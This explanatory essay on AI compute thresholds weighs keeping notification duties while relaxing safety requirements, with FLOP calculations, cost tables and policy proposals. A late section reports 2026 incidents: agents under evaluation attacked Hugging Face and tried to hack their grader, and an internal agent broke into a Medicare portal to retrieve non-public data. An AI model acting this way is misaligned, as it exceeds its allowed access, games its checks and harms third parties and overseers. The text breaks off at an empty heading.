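# Raising or relaxing AI compute thresholds: how notification duties can be kept apart from safety requirements

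## Compute thresholds and the duties attached to them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an artificial intelligence model's developer has a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office, set one at 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a standard way of deciding which obligations apply to which organisations. It also calls them imperfect, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold takes effect at a single point.

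A notification duty obliges a developer to tell the government that it plans or has begun a large training run, and who is conducting it. A substantive requirement obliges the developer to address risk, for example by testing the model, limiting its dangerous uses, protecting it from theft or submitting to an audit. Legislators often attach both to the same compute threshold, so a government that raises the threshold to spare developers the requirements can lose the notifications too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to cross the European threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the European Commission had not committed to one.

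### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

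According to Heim and Koessler, the most important reason to base a legal threshold on training compute is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models may pose greater risks. Their other reasons are more practical, and one of them is timing. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips and a large budget before a big run starts, so it already knows roughly how much compute the run will take. A capability threshold, meaning a trigger based on what a model can do in tests, cannot prompt advance notice of a run because there is no model to test until training is well under way.

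Compute is also easy to measure. The developer multiplies a few numbers that it has on file, whereas a serious evaluation of a model's abilities takes specialists, who still disagree about methods. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model's design or training data, because the company that supplies the chips knows how many ran and for how long. Heim and Koessler add that cost rises with compute, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. However, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

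### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two methods. One counts operations from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text that the model processes). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explain the factor of 6 in their summary of estimation methods. In the forward pass, the model performs two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, and the two passes together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models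 that use only some of their parameters at a time, it overstates the total unless P counts only the parameters in use.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, so training takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. This run exceeds the European threshold by a factor of 3.6 but falls well short of the old American one, so it is a useful test case for most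 of what follows.

An outsider could also estimate the run's compute from a cloud bill. The run takes 25 million chip-hours, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, as the Institute for Law & AI's article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. Using only the bill and the chip's specification, an outsider could calculate that the run used at most 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure for 100% utilisation, and so stayed below 10^26. They could also be fairly sure that it passed 10^25, since it would fall short only if utilisation were under about 11%. This requires no knowledge of the model, but a developer that owns its data centre has no outside supplier to produce such a bill. External checking is largely hypothetical for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers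 reported themselves.

Utilisation is the main weakness of the hardware method. Sevilla and colleagues suggested assuming 30% for language models, but the real value varies a lot. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula stage by stage. Using utilisation rates measured on its smaller model, the developer estimated the larger one's compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting one type of language model into another, does the reverse calculation, converting 6 × P × D to chip-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation. It predicts about 77,500 chip-hours for a model called LLaDA, whose developers reported 130,000. LLaDA's unusual training procedure, which the simple formula does not describe well, may explain part of the gap.

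An outsider who has to guess at utilisation might be wrong by a factor of two, which matters mainly when the run is close to the threshold. The Commission asks developers for estimates that they believe are accurate to within 30%, but a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could still have used slightly more than 10^25. Counting conventions can also cause errors. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some software counts a combined multiply-and-add instruction as one operation, while chip makers usually count it as two.

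A compute threshold also depends on which operations count toward the total. The Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, known as pre-training. They reasoned in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. In the example, an extra 14% would bring the total to 4.1 × 10^25. Executive Order 14110 had no rule on which operations to count, according to *Defending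 Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), so its 10^26 threshold and the European 10^25 threshold may not have covered quite the same computation.

### What a threshold can trigger

The law can impose light or heavy duties on a developer that exceeds a compute threshold. The table lists these duties roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What government learns |
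|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter its name on an official list | Who trains models at this scale, though not necessarily which runs are in progress |
| Notice of a run | Report a planned or current run, with its operator and estimated compute | That the run exists, how big it is and who is responsible |
| Reporting of test results and security | Hand over the results it has and describe how it protects the model | What the developer has found out for itself, which may be nothing |
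| Mandatory testing | Carry out tests of dangerous capabilities, whether or not it had planned to | What the model can do, if the law also obliges the developer to send in the results |
| Mitigation and security | Reduce the risks it finds and guard the model against theft | Little, unless a reporting duty comes with it |
| Audit | Open its records and systems to an independent examiner | Whether the developer's own account is accurate |
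| Approval, or licensing | Wait for an authority's consent before it starts or continues | Whatever the application must contain, before the activity goes ahead |

Duties that demand more of a developer do not necessarily give the government more information. A duty to mitigate can be expensive for a company and leave the authorities no better informed, while a one-page notice costs almost nothing and gives them information they may have no other way of getting. A licensing regime always includes notice, even if the statute doesn't mention it, because developers must reveal their plans to apply for permission. A legislature that abolishes the licence therefore has to write a separate notification duty if it wants to keep one.

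*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the requirements on AI companies into four broad groups: notice before a frontier training run, information about security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. All four are duties to supply information, so a company could comply with all of them and still release the same model.

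The line between notification duties and safety requirements is less clear in practice, especially for test results. Executive Order 14110 required developers to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Heim and Koessler read the order as not requiring the red-teaming itself, but they thought it pushed companies strongly towards testing, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible to its regulator. A reporting duty can therefore change what developers do even if it contains no substantive requirement, and developers may well experience it as one.

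The AI Act has a shared threshold, meaning that one number triggers both notification duties and safety requirements. Above 10^25 FLOP, a developer must notify the Commission, evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks and secure the model against intrusion. An American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, had separate thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as requiring pre-registration and benchmark tests at lower levels of compute, and a safety plan and a permit at higher ones.

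The AI Act requires both notice of a training run and reports of incidents, such as theft of the model or serious harm from its use. Neither can replace the other. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so a government that receives nothing else will not know about most of the training in its jurisdiction. Notice is given whether or not anything goes wrong, but it does not warn of a particular failure.

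How early the notice comes depends on when the notification period starts. The example run passes 10^25 FLOP on about its eighteenth day. If the law gave the developer two weeks from then, it might notify the government on day 32, with training half finished. The AI Act also allows two weeks, but counts from when the developer knows its model will cross the threshold, if that is earlier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose tying notification to when the developer commits resources to pre-training, which is normally before the run begins.

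### Ways to relax a regime

People who call for a looser regime can mean at least five different things, and the consequences for notification vary.

Raising a shared threshold is the bluntest option. If the European threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 and nothing else changed, the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 run would not have to perform tests or send a notice under these rules. The same would be true for every other model between the old and new thresholds.

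A legislature that meant to cover only the few largest developers may have to raise its threshold to keep doing so, even if it does not intend to relax the rules. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. Computation also gets cheaper, so smaller companies eventually cross a fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time of writing. Whatever the motive, runs between the old and new thresholds go unreported.

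A government can instead raise only the threshold for safety requirements. If notification stays at 10^25 and testing and mitigation move to 10^26, the developer in the example must still notify the regulator but need not do anything more. The upper trigger could also be a capability threshold instead of an amount of compute, and the regulator would then use the notices to identify which models to examine.

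Case-by-case exemptions leave the thresholds unchanged. A developer above the threshold tries to show that its model does not warrant the requirements, a procedure known as rebuttal. The AI Act has such a procedure, and under the Commission's guidelines the requirements continue to apply until the Commission accepts the developer's arguments. The developer still has to notify, since it makes its case in the notification itself, and it must notify again if the facts change substantially. Officials have to examine every claim. Exempting a whole class of developers avoids that work, but a carelessly drafted exemption can also remove the duty to notify.

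Trimming the requirements keeps the same developers in scope but reduces what they must do. A legislature might drop an audit, or require one round of testing instead of several. The notification duty remains unless the legislature cuts it too, and cutting it saves little because notification is usually among the cheapest requirements.

Suspending enforcement leaves the law unchanged but removes the penalty for breaking it, for a time or indefinitely. The EU's AI Act began in a similar position. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected developers with a qualifying model in training to notify it within two weeks of that date, but it had no power to enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Unless a government keeps enforcing notification during a suspension, developers that would rather stay unnoticed face no penalty for failing to notify,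 and those that do notify are likely to be the ones the authorities already knew about.

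## The case for keeping notification while changing the requirements

Supporters of separate thresholds want developers to keep reporting every large training run to the government, even if their other legal requirements are relaxed. Much of their case comes from Heim and Koessler's account of what a regulator can infer from training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is connected to risk by three links. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to make the model more capable at practical tasks. Greater capability tends to increase risk, because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and will rely on it in more important settings. Heim and Koessler consider all three links imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others ability has seemed to jump after a gradual improvement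 in loss. Risk also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies.

Each imperfect link between compute and risk weakens the correlation between them. As an invented illustration, suppose there are three links, each a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the errors are independent. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A regulator could reasonably use a measure of that quality to choose which models to look at, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which ones need expensive safeguards.

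Heim and Koessler draw two rules from this. The cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duties it triggers should be. The stricter a duty, the higher its threshold should be, other things being equal, so that it covers fewer developers. They therefore treat compute as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold notifies the government and examines its model, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and assesses the risk thoroughly only if it does.

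Heim and Koessler allow some safeguards to depend on compute alone. For example, a developer may need to protect a model from theft during training, before anyone can test the finished version. They accept such precautions as long as the developer can drop them if the model proves safe. They are also less worried about burdensome requirements based on compute if the threshold is so high that only a few rich companies exceed it.

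The later decisions should rest on capabilities, even though risk is what matters. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that a limit on risk itself would be better in theory. American aviation authorities set such a limit when they say that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI nearly that reliably. Koessler and colleagues would therefore have companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push a model past that limit, and test for those capabilities. The test results, more than any estimate of risk, would then trigger additional safeguards.

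Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary written after California's governor questioned such thresholds, defends a similar two-stage system, in which developers would test every model above the threshold and the government would restrict a model only if the results justified it. Its main argument is that without a filter, regulators would have to demand expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such danger, and many startups could not afford them. This shows that regulators need some cheap filter, though not necessarily compute. The article prefers compute because many of the alternatives, such as a model's number of users, are unknown until after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more guarded. It recommends choosing each threshold to suit the purpose of the rule, and concludes that compute, if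 legislators use it at all, may work best as a cheap initial screen.

Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold to trigger evaluations as well as notices. A law that required notice at 10^25 FLOP and tests only at 10^26 would follow their rule that stricter duties should have higher thresholds, but it would leave the 3.6 × 10^25 run untested. The government would know that the model existed but not whether it was dangerous, unless it also had the power to order tests of particular models.

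### When to move a threshold

Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise any compute threshold over time, and they give reasons for moving it in either direction. Governments set thresholds as a precaution, because models of a certain size might be dangerous. The main reason to raise a threshold would be experience showing that those models pose little risk. It could also rise if society became better at coping with attacks and failures, or if AI turned out to help defenders more than attackers.

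The main reason to lower a compute threshold is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. As they reach the same capabilities with less compute, a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. An increase in the number or skill of malicious actors would be another reason to lower it.

More efficient training, however, also puts powerful models within reach of startups and academics. A regulator that lowers the threshold to keep up with capabilities imposes costs on many small developers and creates more work for itself. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible regulatory dilemma. Cheaper computation adds to the pressure for a higher threshold, but a lower training cost does not make a model safer. A regulator that raises the threshold for that reason accepts more risk in return for a lighter burden.

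Separate thresholds make it easier for a government to reduce the burden on small developers without missing dangerous models. It can raise the threshold for testing while holding or lowering the threshold for notification. With a shared threshold, it has to choose between these goals. Separation only partly solves the problem, because notification does not make a model safe. If smaller models do become dangerous, the threshold for safety requirements would have to come down as well.

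Improvements made after training are another reason for a low notification threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. It suggests that governments could set oversight at a lower level to leave a safety buffer. Even a fivefold gain would make the model in the example perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, above the old American threshold. Requiring only a notice from every developer inside a buffer that wide would burden them far less than requiring tests.

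#### Fixed and moving thresholds

Legislators can keep a threshold current by setting a fixed number that a regulator updates, as the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 did, or by tying the threshold to the largest model trained so far, so that it moves automatically. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold that stays at one-tenth of the largest model's compute. They would still let regulators adjust it, since a formula cannot reflect new knowledge about risk.

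*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would be covered by fixed compute thresholds and by thresholds set relative to the largest model. It projects total spending on AI compute and uses data from 2017 to 2023 to estimate how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. The median forecast for released models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) at the end of 2028. Above 10^26 FLOP, the median rises from 7 to 81. By contrast, the number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest model stays at about 14 to 16.

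These forecasts are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the moving threshold runs from 6 to 35 models a year, and the underlying database leaves out many less prominent models. Kumar and Manning found that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but they had fitted it to data from those same years, which makes this weaker support than a test on new data. Still, the contrast between a growing count and a fairly steady one doesn't depend on the exact figures, because it follows from rapid growth in compute.

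A steady workload would suit a regulator, but a moving threshold can also exclude models that are no less capable than before. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP, which sets the threshold at 10^25 and puts the example run in scope. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they reach 3.6 × 10^26 after about 11 months, raising the threshold to 3.6 × 10^25. From then on, a developer could repeat the example run without exceeding the threshold.

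A government might therefore prefer a fixed threshold for notices and a moving one for requirements. With the fixed threshold, officials would continue to learn about runs of a given size. They would also learn from the notices how large the largest run was, which they need to know to calculate the moving threshold.

### Removing duties once models prove safe

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) warn that a law could easily be overinclusive and underinclusive at the same time. It is overinclusive if it covers large models that turn out to pose few or manageable risks. The government will eventually be confident that those models don't merit special attention, and will want to remove the duties attached to them. The law is underinclusive if models below the threshold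 come to deserve attention, for example because developers have trained them on the outputs of larger ones.

They also argue that excluding a particular group of developers, or giving it lighter duties, is often a more effective way to spare that group than moving the threshold. For example, a law could require smaller companies to file certain reports but not to perform the same evaluations as larger ones, which is close to what supporters of separate thresholds want. They recommend that more laws define "covered model" separately for different duties, so that changing one definition doesn't change the others.

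Exemption procedures would allow relief from the requirements after the law takes effect. A model might qualify if it had been in use for months without materially adding to a specific risk, or if people had stopped using it. The legislature would have to decide whether an exemption requires the developer's own word, a third party's certificate or a regulator's approval, and whether it should expire.

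*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a government could raise or even eliminate a threshold if models trained with that much compute proved safe. If the same threshold triggers both notification and safety testing, this would also end the notices for those models. But evidence that today's models are safe may not apply to next year's, which may have a different design or an inexperienced developer. If the government removes the testing requirement but keeps the notices, it can still find out when someone begins a training run unlike those it has evidence about.

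Revising thresholds requires a procedure. Arnold and Bernardo identify three common worries: that sudden changes will upset companies' plans, that agencies will stretch the law beyond its purpose, and that agencies lack the expertise to update it well. They suggest reviews at predictable intervals, a clause stating the purpose and limits of future updates, and a competent body with access to data and expert advice. A survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, offers some evidence that fixed intervals help. It found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules if they had a clear deadline. According to Arnold and Bernardo, the final draft of California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation.

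### One run under different reforms

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government, test their models and adopt safeguards above a single shared threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how each way of relaxing that law would affect the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run.

| Reform | What the developer must still do | What government still knows |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the shared threshold to 10^26 | Nothing under this law | Only what it learns from the press or other laws |
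| Raise only the threshold for tests and safeguards to 10^26 | Notify | That the run exists, its size and its operator |
| Require safeguards only above a capability threshold | Notify and test, then adopt safeguards if the results call for them | The contents of the notice, and the test results if the law requires the developer to submit them |
| Accept the developer's rebuttal | Notify, supply evidence and report any substantial change | The contents of the notice and the evidence for the exemption |
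| Exempt the developer's whole class | Notify, if the exemption covers only tests and safeguards | The contents of the notice, or nothing if the exemption is wider |
| Trim the tests to a single round | Notify, test once and adopt safeguards | The contents of the notice, and perhaps one set of results that may go out of date |
| Suspend enforcement of the whole law | Everything on paper, but with no penalty for ignoring it | Whatever the developer chooses to send |

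Raising the shared threshold is the only reform in the table that is certain to end the duty to notify. A legislature can limit an exemption or suspension to safety requirements and leave the duty to notify in place. The EU was similarly selective when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models.

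### What separate thresholds would cost

A calculation with invented figures shows why supporters think notification is worth keeping. Suppose developers conduct 40 runs above 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 10 of those exceed 10^26. Each notice takes 20 hours of staff time, and each set of tests takes 2,000. The numbers of runs are not far from Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 45 and 7 models by the end of 2025.

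| Regime | Hours on notices | Hours on tests | Total hours | Runs in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold at 10^25 | 800 | 80,000 | 80,800 | 40 |
| Shared threshold at 10^26 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,200 | 10 |
| Notices at 10^25, tests at 10^26 | 800 | 20,000 | 20,800 | 40 |

Raising the shared threshold saves developers 60,600 hours. Separating the thresholds saves 60,000 hours, or 99% as much, because developers still spend 600 hours reporting 30 runs that would otherwise go unreported.

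The 99% does not depend on how many runs there are. If a notice takes N hours and a set of tests takes T, the separate thresholds preserve a share of the saving equal to

T ÷ (T + N)

With these figures, the share is 2,000 ÷ 2,020, or about 99%. It would still be 91% if a notice took 200 hours, but would fall to half if a notice took as long as the tests. The argument therefore holds even if the estimated time for a notice is much too low. It would fail if legislators kept adding to the notice until it resembled the requirements they had removed.

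Most of the hours saved compared with the original regime come from not testing 30 models. Whether skipping those tests is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the models are, which the calculation leaves out. The government could recover some of the lost safety by using the notices to select models for testing. If it selected 5 of the 30, the total would rise by 10,000 hours to 30,800, well under half of the original 80,800.

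### What the argument assumes

The case for separation depends on notices taking little work to file, being truthful and timely, and being read. The first condition is the easiest to defend. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that companies already produce much of the information that a disclosure rule would require, and that governments can reduce the work further with a good reporting system and fewer duplicate requests. But it does not estimate the hours involved, and a developer that had to file different notices in several jurisdictions would have more work than one that could send the same form to all of them.

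Transformer argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about it, given a good chance of eventually getting caught. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime could independently verify by technical means that developers had disclosed all relevant runs, so it is hard to say how likely they are to be caught. A developer close to the threshold could also choose a conveniently low estimate of a run's compute without hiding the run.

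How early a notice arrives depends mainly on when the law starts the notification period. A notice that arrived after a model's release would still help the government count large models, but it would be too late for the selective testing in the cost example.

Finally, officials have to read the notices and be able to act on them. A government with too few staff to follow up 40 notices might learn no more than one that received 10, and developers would have spent the extra 600 hours for nothing.

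## The case that notification without requirements is too little

A notice gives the government the size of a training run and the identity of its operator. It contains nothing about what the finished model can do, how well the developer guards it, or what officials may do if it proves dangerous. Critics of relaxed requirements think a government could keep every notification duty and still lose much of its oversight. They have four main reasons: information about danger exists only if someone tests for it, companies test more when they have to report the results, a regulator without standards has no grounds to act, and legislatures are slow to restore requirements they have removed.

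### Information that nobody has to produce

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at first asked only for transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that he had expected developers' disclosures to show legislators which risks needed rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation. He proposes that qualified third parties be required to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

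Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and covers only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A large company that conducted the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run would have to test the model, publish a summary and engage an independent evaluator, while a startup would be exempt. The financial limits would thus spare small developers without raising the compute threshold. If notices were instead required at 10^25 FLOP and tests at 10^26, neither company would have to test, so the government might have no results to request.

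A notice would reveal especially little about AI systems that do AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know, including which research tasks AI can perform, how far each company has automated its own research, and how it manages the risks. Companies have no legal duty to disclose the vast majority of this, and a run's FLOP total reveals none of it. But Fist and colleagues would confine legal mandates mainly to risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection, and let companies share the rest voluntarily. Their proposal goes well beyond notice of a run but does not include the mandatory tests that Amodei wants.

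### Reporting as a reason to test

A duty to report test results can push companies to run tests, as Heim and Koessler argued about Executive Order 14110. If a legislature limits the duty to reporting a training run's size and operator, that pressure disappears.

Without a requirement, the largest developers might keep testing their models, but they could also stop. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that the major companies already test their models before release and use third-party testers. In June 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued that the law might have to keep companies disclosing their safety measures, because their incentives could shift as models became more powerful.

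Reporting alone puts little pressure on developers if they choose what goes into the report. thezvi worries that a company could easily satisfy a risk-report requirement without saying much, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, alongside its own safety policy. This is a reason for the law to specify the tests as well as the report, which would again impose a substantive requirement.

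### Grounds to act

If a notice worries an official who has no power to demand more information, the developer can decline to answer questions. Even if the developer gives an alarming answer, it may have broken no rule if there is no safety standard. Amodei would give the government power to block or reverse a model's release, much as American aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He would limit this power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

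The EU AI Act's duties on testing, risk reduction and security already give officials standards to enforce. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Article 55, which sets out these duties, also requires developers to document their adversarial testing and report serious incidents promptly. Officials can compare a developer's conduct with these requirements, but if the law required only notice, they could check only whether the notice had arrived and was accurate.

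Even mandatory testing may leave a regulator weak. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. In a critique of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

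### Restoring what a legislature has removed

The argument that requirements are hard to restore rests mostly on how slowly legislatures act. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the latest policy proposals are at least a year behind the technology. He is writing about new laws, but a legislature would have to go through the same process to restore a repealed requirement. If that took two years and the largest training runs continued to grow fourfold a year, they would be 16 times larger when the requirement returned.

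This objection is weaker against raising a threshold than against repealing a duty, because a regulator with authority to lower the threshold again would not need a new statute. It would still need evidence and political support.

A similar worry arises when federal law overrides state law, because the states lose their rules whether or not the federal replacement works. In 2025, Amodei and a bipartisan group of attorneys general opposed a Republican proposal to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei warned that the country could end up with neither state action nor a national policy. Anthropic's 2026 framework would let Congress override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. The company's record on this is disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of a leaked Anthropic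 draft bill that would have displaced significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a model.

### Developers who asked for binding rules

OpenAI also called for mandatory rules in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress for common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to depend on capabilities and to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to startups or researchers far from the frontier.

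These companies have commercial reasons to favour regulation. When OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 in August, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of its intention. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Both companies would exempt small developers, which answers the simplest version of that charge, but costly rules could still discourage a company about to outgrow the exemption. Their requests make it harder to argue that the largest developers cannot bear the requirements, but they are not evidence about what a smaller company could afford.

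### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being evaluated attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

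The government would have learned from notice of the training run that OpenAI was training a large model, which it would have expected anyway. It would not have learned about the evaluation, the agents' access to outside systems or the chance that they would attack a third party. More testing would not necessarily have helped either, since the attack happened during a test. The most relevant requirement would have been a containment rule that made OpenAI isolate agents during evaluations and stop them if they got out.

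The other incident came to light much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards usual in public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

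The delay had three parts, and a different duty bears on each.

| Period | Length | Duty that might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 54 days | Monitoring of internal agents |
| From then until OpenAI told Services Australia | 29 days | An incident report with a deadline |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office learned of it | 9 days | An official channel for such reports |

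Notice of a training run would not have affected the first two periods. It might have helped with the last, if Australia had required such notices and used them to give each developer a named contact in government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. It could wait because companies could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

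An incident-reporting law would have removed that discretion but only part of the delay. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the same deadline, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the breach. The law would also have to define a reportable incident clearly enough to cover a case like this one. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 American law on cyber incidents that still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after it passed.

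Once Australian officials knew about the breach, they had few ways to respond. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian press report, the agent had broken no current law, and nobody expected OpenAI to face consequences. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and now plans a safety regulator. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, summarising a Guardian report, lists six duties the government will consider for AI companies, none of which is to give notice of training runs. Companies would have to maintain safety controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, give independent evaluators access, publish safety frameworks and respond to new standards.

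Existing requirements did not prevent either incident. Article 55 already applied in Europe, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. It is also unclear whether duties written for models on the European market covered an agent OpenAI was using internally. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how well requirements would have worked if enforced.

Requirements tied to a model's release may come too late. Amodei's June proposals concentrated on the power to block deployment. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out broader principles for legislation. As summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), these include risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using the model internally. Authorities could also halt training or internal use that posed unacceptable risks.

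### Evaluators inside the company

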